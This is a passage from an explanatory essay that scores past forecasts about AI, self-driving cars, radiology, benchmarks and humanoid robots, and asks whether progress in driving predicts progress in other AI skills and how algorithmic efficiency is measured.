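Brooks reasoned that Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 during 2027. But Waymo had already grown from five cities to 15 in the first ten months of 2026, and it would reach 50 by growing a little more than threefold again. His early call was therefore less safe than he thought, though Waymo's fleet is growing too slowly to make another tripling likely.

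The other two early calls were that no major city would reserve a substantial area for driverless cars before 2027, and that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before then. Both look right. But he also predicted that a city would reserve such an area by 2031, and he now says that prediction is in grave danger. It is his only car prediction with a "by" date, and so the only one that could show he was too optimistic.

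### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, marks this one as missed.

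Hinton's forecast was bad career advice. A doctor who began training as a radiologist in the United States in 2016 would have finished around 2021, when Hinton's first date passed, and easily found work. In 2025 US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

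He has a better case on images. A Swedish trial, reported by Gommers and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

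The trial compared radiologists working with AI to radiologists working without it. It did not test whether AI alone could do better, which is closer to what Hinton predicted, and it covered only one kind of image.

Better image reading also removes only part of a radiologist's job. The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. If reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time, that cut would save about 18% of their working time, and a rise of about a fifth in the number of patients would use up the saving. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and somebody must take responsibility for the diagnosis.

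So Hinton's forecast about skill was probably too early, while his forecast about jobs has so far been wrong in direction.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth looked faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

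In February METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That was one doubling short of Cotra's median forecast, with ten months of the forecast period left. Seven weeks after making the forecast, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But at METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would grow to about 80 hours in December, and even the low end of 5.3 hours would grow to about 36. Cotra's median was almost certainly too low, and her 80th percentile probably was too.

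### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd had made a similar mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored his own and others' forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Some came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. Its members gave numerical forecasts in advance, so nobody could choose the questions after seeing the outcomes.

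On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The share of problems it got wrong fell from 60% to 6% in about nine months, a tenfold drop, or one "nine" of accuracy.

His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also too low. He expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

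According to Todd, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Todd judges company leaders slightly too optimistic, since events they expected within six months usually took six to 18. A delay from six months to 18 is short in absolute terms, but it triples the predicted wait, so "slightly" understates the error.

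Most forecasters underestimated how soon AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, which gave him a Brier score of 0.86, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%.

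Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, which can mislead when scores are low. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so an AI that has just gained two points may soon gain ten.

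Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he considers that forecast correct. His forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach only $90 billion by then, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

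Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as misses, both too slow. Two misses are weak evidence of bias, because if errors were equally likely in either direction, both would be too slow a quarter of the time. The other panel members' errors are stronger evidence, because there were many and most went in the same direction.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known fast forecast erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that to about 75%. At 75%, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen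 after 32 months. Revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

It would also be unfair to mark the scenario's forecast wrong on 1 January 2028. The scenario presented 2027 as the single most likely year, but the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later because they allowed for a long delay.

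Their later forecasts moved in both directions. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought it forward to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), partly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

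### The revisions of November 2026

Within days of METR estimating that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

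In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. They suspect the model because the result was so unlikely under it, but they have not yet worked out what was wrong. They still use a version of that model for some of the new dates, though simpler extrapolations also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

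Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI had difficulty with high-school competition problems, and two years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because a company only needs to know that a new method works, while mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. But many ideas in AI research, unlike proofs, can only be checked with an expensive experiment.

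Some people think the revisions went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many forecasters were correcting for evidence they should have noticed months earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, and not whether that would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every field. People who expect a long wait for such AI often accept that AI research may be automated soon, but they doubt that this will quickly lead to it, because it may need data from outside AI research.

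In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed.

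Nobody can score these forecasts yet. Kokotajlo gave his 2027 forecast slightly better than even odds, so if it fails, that miss alone will not show that he was badly calibrated.

### The results together

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI beats radiologists at reading images within five years, or perhaps ten | AI with radiologists beat two radiologists at breast screening, reported in 2026 | Probably too early |
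| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Record US training places in 2025 | Wrong direction so far |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in ten cities no earlier than 2025 | Waymo reached ten in March 2026 | About right |
| Brooks, 2018: pick-up and drop-off anywhere in a service area no earlier than 2032 | About 2024, if remote assistance is allowed | Too late by about eight years, or still open |
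| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 | Too late by about 28 years |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: pace of measured progress | About 75% of the predicted pace | Too early |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too late |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too late |
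| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Probably far longer | Too late |

Simple extrapolation also succeeded in predicting AI's own forecasting ability. People who extended the trend had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). By November, AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

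### Which forecasts people remember

Most collections of AI forecasts are biased samples. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so every settled entry is a failure. In its oldest entry, from 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The example is a useful warning about experts' confidence, but the archive can't show how often experts are wrong.

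AI Forecast Ledger includes successes, but it covers the most publicized predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, of which one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four, including Hinton's, were all too optimistic about how much AI would do by a given date. Publicized predictions are usually bold, so a list of them will make forecasters look too optimistic even if less prominent forecasters are too cautious. The survey answer of 2054 was decades too late, but it came from a thousand questionnaire responses and left no famous quotation for people to remember.

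Forecasters also choose what to predict, and their scores don't cover what they leave out. In 2018, Brooks nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided against it because he didn't understand the market. He also made no prediction about launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, and was surprised when they grew 38% a year for eight years.

The results also depend on the period chosen. Todd scored forecasts over 18 months in which AI progressed unusually fast. Someone who scored forecasts about self-driving cars from 2016 to 2021 would have concluded that almost everyone was too optimistic.

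There are also fewer independent cases than rows in the table. Cotra, Todd and the superforecasters were all predicting the effects of the same technology, and Cotra and Todd both allowed for the possibility that the faster trend since 2024 would fade. If it had, most of their errors would have shrunk or changed direction together. Most of the November revisions also rely on a single METR report. Driving, radiology and language models are perhaps three separate cases, too few to show whether AI forecasts in general are too optimistic or too cautious.

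Three cases are also too few to show why the forecasts were wrong. The forecasts that overestimated how fast AI would progress were mostly older, concerned physical or medical work, and depended on regulators and employers. Those that underestimated it were mostly recent and concerned skills that a computer can check. Any of these differences could explain the errors.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) favors the difference between technology and society as an explanation for which forecasts were right. In Nardo's view, Kokotajlo's earlier forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* was mostly right about technology, including chatbots that became agents, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Revenue is a partial counterexample, because it depends on customers as well as technology and still grew faster than superforecasters expected.

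One of Erdil's predictions for 2027 should help distinguish between these explanations. He expects AI to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The forecast is recent, concerns physical work, and does not depend on a regulator's permission.

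## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over whether driving predicts other AI skills

In early 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He repeated the bet about a dozen times because nearly everyone disagreed with him. He lost, because only Phoenix clearly counted by the deadline. Christiano then wrote about what his mistake implied for the rest of AI, and the dispute since has mostly been about the arguments he raised.

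### Christiano's bets

Christiano put the chance of ten cities at 60% in April 2016, 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and less than 50% by 2018. He later thought 30% to 40% would have been right in 2016, when he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the exact date depended on unforeseeable events such as the pandemic.

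Most people he spoke to in technology and universities thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. This doesn't fit the usual story that everyone was wildly optimistic about self-driving cars. These conversations are a biased sample, since people who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him. Still, they suggest that the executives who promised driverless cars by 2020 were more optimistic than their engineers.

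The result also depended on which cities counted as having a service. In July 2023 Cruise had waiting lists in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix and had announced several more cities. A lenient judge might have put the total closer to ten than to one, but Cruise stopped operating all its driverless cars three months later.

Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). That was about ten years after Christiano's first bet, and he had allowed a little over seven years.

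### How his second forecast did

In 2023 Christiano also made a new forecast of when the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. His median was about two and a half years, or around January 2026. He gave three and a half years for a stricter version, in which the service had to cover more than half of each city's commutes.

| What counts | When the tenth city qualified | Compared with his median |
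|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 50 largest cities, including services for invited riders | April 2026 | About 3 months late |
| The same, but open to anyone without an invitation | 20 August 2026 at the earliest | At least 7 months late |
| More than half of commutes covered | Probably not yet | Median is around January 2027 |

Only nine of Waymo's ten areas in February qualified, because Orlando is the 58th largest city. Nashville, the 20th largest, became the tenth to qualify in April. This count leaves out Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, which the Associated Press (2026) described as still testing in a few cities.

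At first Waymo admitted only riders it had invited from a list. It opened to everyone in Miami in April (Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026)), in Nashville in June, in Dallas on 4 August and in Houston on 20 August. On 8 July Waymo claimed to have "over 10 cities" where anyone could download an app and ride. It served only 11 cities at the time, and its later announcements show that at least two of them, Dallas and Houston, still required an invitation.

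The stricter version will probably be late too. Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that Waymo started there with dozens of cars in an area of about 60 square miles, excluding highways and the airport. The city covers about 500 square miles. Downtown has more than its share of jobs, but about an eighth of the land is unlikely to include half the places people commute between.

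Christiano's second forecast was good. He missed by three to about seven months on a 30-month forecast, even though Cruise, one of the two companies he was relying on, collapsed soon after he made it.

### What he concluded about other skills

Christiano thought that in all of machine learning, the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks to someone who only follows test scores. He had underestimated it in driving and, before he worked in the field, in other kinds of AI.

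He did not think the need for reliability would hold back other skills as much. Driving is unusual even for people, because most minutes are easy and the driver's main job is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. A programmer can write tests, think again and repair the code before anyone uses it. In many other jobs, the rare important moments are opportunities, and missing one is not a disaster.

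He also questioned the assumption that driving is easy and that AI should therefore master it long before it can do science. Evolution has made people extremely good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving may feel easy to us but be as hard for a machine as engineering. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. If it applies here, slow progress on driving is little reason to expect slow progress on work that people find difficult.

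Losing the bets made Christiano only slightly more sceptical about AI in general. He gave about a 30% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert, would arrive by July 2033. The insiders he knew in self-driving had thought his driving forecast too optimistic, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. This is a real difference between the two cases, though people who expect AI to arrive soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

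### The case that driving is a good guide

In January 2025 Lee wrote that the mood of the AI industry felt a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when he was an optimist.

The comparison has poorly predicted how quickly AI would find customers. Two years after 2018, the US public could hail driverless taxis only in some Phoenix suburbs. Less than two years after Lee's article, OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion in annualized revenue. But Lee's title asked whether AI *timelines* were too aggressive, and the most ambitious timelines are for AI that can replace experts in every field. High revenue from a useful assistant doesn't show that such AI is close, just as the commercial success of driver assistance didn't show that cars could do without a driver.

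Andrej Karpathy made a more detailed argument in his October 2025 interview with Patel. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. By his account, quoted in Electrek (2025), Karpathy rode in a Google car around Palo Alto for about 30 minutes in 2013 with no interventions. He concluded then that self-driving cars were imminent.

That ride was weak evidence of the car's reliability. If it covered 15 miles without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the car fails less than once every 5 miles. A company that wants 500,000 miles between failures would need a car 100,000 times as reliable as that. The car may well have been much better than the ride showed, but a passenger couldn't have known.

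Karpathy thinks the same gap exists wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in critical software. A faulty line of code can expose the personal records of hundreds of millions of people. Patel said a coding agent would be much harder to deploy if it had to go seven years without a mistake, which he said is the average for human drivers. He added that an agent writes code constantly, so it gets through seven years of human work much sooner. If an agent produced half a year's code every week, at that rate it would make a mistake every 14 weeks, and a company running a thousand such agents would have one every two or three hours. Waymo had the same problem in closed freeway lanes, where errors were rare for each car but frequent across its large fleet.

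Karpathy's march of nines does not imply that progress slows down, since a car that gains nines at a steady rate is improving exponentially. If the company hires more people and buys more computing each year, the car improves even faster. The argument is a reason to expect a long wait only because the required reliability is so far above that of the first good demonstration.

The amount of work per nine may not be constant, either. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that rate, reliability doubled every six to nine months. METR estimated, mostly from data collected after he left, that it doubled every 20 months, which is one nine every five and a half years. Both estimates are rough, but if they are right, Tesla's later nines took longer than its earlier ones.

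Brooks argued before 2020 that an AI able to do everything a person can would have to be able to drive, so general AI could not arrive before self-driving cars. That is true by definition if "everything" includes physical work, but we can't infer from it the order in which narrower skills will arrive. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026, when no car could yet drive everywhere a person can.

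### The case that it is a poor guide

A car has to get each moment right the first time, while a program or a proof can be wrong many times before anyone relies on it. If an AI solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a checker reliably recognizes a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An AI that succeeds 10% of the time then has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in 44. It gains two nines by using more computing, without getting better at the task. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Real attempts are less so, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, but driving software can't use this method at all once the car is moving.

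The checker has to be very good. Suppose only 1% of attempts are correct and the checker wrongly accepts a fraction f of the bad ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × f)

If f is 5%, only 17% of accepted answers are right, compared with 99% if f is 0.01%. Formal proofs are close to the second case, while ordinary software tests are closer to the first, as METR's finding about rejected code changes suggests. An AI's advantage is therefore smaller in coding than in mathematics.

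Patel raised three other objections in the interview. One was that much of the decade of work on driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. A current model has some idea of what a person waving at traffic wants. Putting AI into a new kind of job might then resemble taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models provide, because they still have many gaps.

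Waymo's expansion gives Patel's comparison some support. After years in only a few places, the company went from five cities to 15 in the first ten months of 2026. But freeways were also a new environment for a system that already worked, and there the system had a serious fault that Waymo's first repair did not fix.

Patel also pointed out that a car's software must respond immediately and fit in the onboard computer, and that serving another customer requires building another car. A company can start another copy of a language model on existing chips for very little money. Karpathy agreed with most of this and said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, but he still expected legal, insurance and social obstacles. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting a traffic cone on the hood, and he expected other kinds of AI to meet similar resistance.

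People who accept Karpathy's reasons for delay disagree about how much those reasons matter. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a slower pace only gives people some more time, which they may or may not use well.

### How many nines a task needs

Christiano and Karpathy seem to disagree about software, but they are mostly talking about different software. Suppose a finished task is worth v and an undetected error costs C. Using the AI is worthwhile, ignoring its price, if its chance of such an error is below

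v / C

If a taxi ride is worth $20 and a fatal crash costs $10 million, a self-driving car breaks even at one such crash per 500,000 rides. If a small change to a company's internal website is worth $200 and an ordinary bug costs $2,000, an AI making such changes breaks even when one in ten has a bug, or one in two if tests catch four-fifths of the bugs. But if the same $200 change is to a hospital's patient database, and the error is a security hole that costs $100 million, the break-even rate is again one in 500,000.

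Going from one error in ten to one in 500,000 takes about 15.6 doublings of reliability. That would take less than five years at METR's latest software pace of 3.6 months per doubling, but 26 years at its driving pace of 20 months. A company could therefore use AI for the website many years before it trusts the AI alone with the database. A survey question about whether "coding" is automated would not show this difference.

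Sidewalk delivery robots are a useful comparison because they also have to find their way among people and traffic, but they are small and slow enough that they rarely hurt anyone. Starship, a company that makes them, had completed 2 million deliveries by October 2021, when Waymo's public driverless service covered only the Phoenix suburbs. Starship reached that scale because its robots could be less reliable than Waymo's cars, not because they were better drivers.

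### Six kinds of work compared

If self-driving cars took so long for the reasons their defenders and critics give, AI should progress slowly on other tasks where those reasons apply and quickly where they don't.

| Work | Cost of an undetected error | Checking before use | Feedback | Computing limit | Physical equipment | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Injury or death | Impossible for most decisions | Quick for mistakes, years for safety | Must run in the car | A car with sensors | State regulators |
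| Coding | Usually small, occasionally huge | Tests catch many errors | Minutes | Loose | None | Usually just the employer |
| Mathematics | Mostly wasted time | Complete for formal proofs | Minutes to days | Loose | None | None |
| Medical imaging | A missed or false diagnosis | A second reader can check | Months or years | Loose | Existing scanners | Medical regulators and hospitals |
| Household robots | Usually breakage, sometimes injury | Rarely possible | Seconds to minutes | Moderate | A robot for each home | Product safety rules and the owner |
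| Open-ended research | Wasted money or a false conclusion | Poor | Weeks to years | Experiments may need a lot | Sometimes a laboratory | Funders, sometimes ethics boards |

Mathematics has the least in common with driving, followed by coding. AI has improved fastest in these two skills, and forecasters have most often been too cautious about them. Medical imaging also fits this pattern, because errors there may not appear for years and AI has so far helped radiologists instead of replacing them.

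Two of the features, the consequences of errors and the need for permission, determine how good a system must be before people use it, but they can't easily explain why it improves slowly. Tesla's supervised software has a driver to catch its mistakes and has been on sale for years, yet its miles between failures doubled only every 12 to 20 months. Slow feedback on rare events, the small onboard computer and the inability to retry are better explanations for that pace.

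The table is also wrong in places. Operating a computer through its screen is easy to practise and check and needs no equipment, so judging by driving, it should have kept up with coding. In METR's 2025 comparison, it was about two years behind.

AI's progress at open-ended research doesn't yet support either side. Errors in research often do little harm, but it is hard to tell a good idea from a bad one, and METR's tests of judgement have no unit from which to calculate a doubling time. AI might be improving at research as fast as at mathematics or as slowly as at driving.

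A more general weakness is that anyone who fills in such a table in late 2026 already knows which skills advanced quickly. Six kinds of work are also too few to separate the effects of six features. Household robots are a fairer test because nobody knows yet how quickly they will improve.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Of the six, household robots share the most features with driving, and their makers are now making promises like those carmakers made in 2016. Most of the attention goes to humanoids, which have a roughly human shape so that they can work in places built for people.

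The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). At that rate, shipments double every five months, as Waymo's weekly rides did between 2023 and 2025.

The total is uncertain, though. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a figure about a tenth lower for the same six months, while the Chinese Institute of Electronics counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The estimates probably use different definitions of a humanoid. They agree that nearly all the robots come from Chinese companies. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts those companies' share above 97%.

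Few of these robots do housework. 吴 (2026), in *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门*, an article in China's National Business Daily on why humanoids rarely reach homes, cites IDC's breakdown of 2025 shipments. Entertainment and commercial shows took 36.8%, and education and research took 24.6%. Collecting training data, guiding visitors and factory work came next, and homes took a very small share. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. A robot that dances for a crowd needs to work for a few minutes on a floor its operators have chosen, much like a car in a demonstration.

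The same article reports two success rates from Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*. Robots completed 89.4% of tasks in simulation but only about 12% in real homes. The newspaper took these numbers from other press reports, and the two tests may have used different tasks, in which case the move from simulation to real homes would not explain the whole gap. Even so, 12% is far below 90%, the first nine of reliability.

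The constant-failure-rate model gives a rough idea of how much robots still have to improve. A robot that completes 12% of its tasks makes an average of −ln(0.12), or 2.1, serious errors per task. To complete 99%, it must average only 0.01, which is a 211-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings.

| Doubling time | Source of the pace | Time from 12% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's software tasks | 2.3 years |
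| 12 months | Tesla owners' tracker | 7.7 years |
| 20 months | METR's estimate for Tesla | 13 years |

Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs, said in 2026 that humanoids would enter homes in three years if things go well and five if they don't. If entering homes requires 99% success, robots would have to halve their errors every five to eight months. That is slower than software agents have been improving but faster than either of the table's estimates for Tesla, and close to the pace implied by Karpathy's guess about his years there. Qian may have had an easier target in mind, since a robot that drops one sock in 20 could still find buyers. Robots that cook would probably have to be far more reliable, because few people would buy one that drops a pan of hot oil once a year.

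Other promises are vaguer. Executives at AgiBot, a large Chinese robot maker, called 2026 the first year of large-scale deployment, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). With tens of thousands of robots shipped, they can defend that claim regardless of what the robots are doing. Analysts at the bank SPDB International were more specific and more cautious. They expected widespread use in homes only after 2030 because homes vary so much and present so many rare situations.

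Cost is another obstacle. The hardware for a high-performance humanoid robot costs 300,000 to 600,000 yuan, or very roughly $40,000 to $85,000. Spread over five years, the lower figure comes to 5,000 yuan a month before repairs.

Robot makers also lack data. Analysts at Guosheng Securities estimate that the industry needs more than 20 times as much good real-world data as it has. Carmakers had an advantage because people bought Teslas for ordinary driving, and the cars recorded data along the way. Few people will pay for a robot that fails at most tasks so that it can learn.

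One response is to make homes easier for robots, as Waymo made roads easier for its cars by mapping them first. In September 2026 the Chinese furniture company Shangpin Zhaipei opened a model home designed for robots. In a demonstration, a robot was asked to find a thermos flask, and the house's control system opened the drawer so that the robot did not have to pull the handle. The company has more than 3 million real floor plans and wants to design new interiors with routes and charging points for robots. This could work well for people refitting an apartment, but it would limit robots to certain homes, as Waymo's service is limited to certain areas.

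Household robots also have some advantages over cars. They can move slowly, stop when unsure, and correct many mistakes by trying again. They may also be able to use larger models. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has a 62-billion-parameter model running on 500 robots, while the largest model in Waymo's scaling study had 118 million parameters. If these advantages matter more than the shortage of data, robots should improve faster than cars did. If robots in unfamiliar homes are still failing at most tasks in 2029, driving will look like a good predictor of progress in physical work generally.

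### Rules for a forecaster

A forecaster should first define the threshold exactly. "Robots in the home" could mean a thousand wealthy customers or a tenth of all households. Christiano's threshold of ten cities was much clearer than most promises about cars, but the date still shifted by at least four months depending on whether invited riders counted. A usable threshold for robots might be that, by the end of 2030, a robot on public sale can clear a dinner table in homes it has never been in, without remote help, 99 times out of 100.

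The next step is to count how many times reliability must double to get from today's measured performance to that threshold. Starting from 12% success, it must double 7.7 times, if clearing a table is about as hard as the tasks in the test. The end of 2030 is 49 months away, so robots would need to double their reliability about every six months. The forecaster can then check whether anything similar has improved that fast. Later doublings can be harder than earlier ones, so the estimate should allow for some slowing. Where no reliable measurement exists, as in open-ended research, a wide range of dates is better than a forecast that borrows its doubling time from coding.

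Adoption needs a separate forecast. If the threshold is sales of a million household humanoids a year, shipments would have to double 4.3 times from the 2026 rate, which is about 50,000 a year by IDC's count, even if every robot went to a home. That would take less than two years if shipments kept doubling every five months, as they have recently, and about four years if they doubled every 11 months, the rate to which Waymo's ride growth slowed. Neither estimate depends on whether the robots can clear a table, and a company can sell many robots for shows before they can do that.

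Christiano's first bet combined the two. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before his deadline, so he was right that the technology could work somewhere by then. He lost because expansion to nine more cities took another five years. If he had given a 70% chance that one city would have a service by 2021, and a 50% chance that companies would then reach ten by July 2023, his overall estimate would have been 35%, in the middle of the range he later thought was right.

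## 2026 to 2036: will today's methods look wasteful?

Any forecast that extends a doubling time assumes that people will keep finding better methods, and each better method makes the last one look wasteful. Today's AI may use far more computing than a later method will need for the same result, it may need far more data or experience than a person does, or companies may be spending money on approaches they will later drop. In ten years, today's methods will very likely look wasteful of computing, but it is harder to say whether they waste data or money.

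### Computing needed for the same result

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that an AI can reach the same result with less computing. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, so the amount needed had halved about every 15 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for text. It collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the year. The computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months).

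Later studies dispute what that number means. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for the others brought the total to less than 100, while the 2024 study implied about 22,000.

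Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the gap. Their main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the curves to the amount of computing that notable models used in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and from better advice on how to divide computing between a larger model and more text.

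This makes the rate depend on the starting point. By the same calculation, a series of ever larger transformers of one type gains 63% a year on LSTMs but nothing on ordinary transformers, over which its advantage stays at a factor of two. A company could therefore measure exponential progress against a 2012 method without having found anything new. However, the comparison with LSTMs relies on a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped at less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing for which the study gives its headline result.

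Better data may also matter more than better designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using every combination of seven model recipes and seven public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and data set together needed about one-fifteenth as much computing as the oldest pair, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Careful selection of text probably helps small models most, since large ones have room for poor text as well. Most of the newer data sets are selected from the same collection of web pages, so this source of progress will run out.

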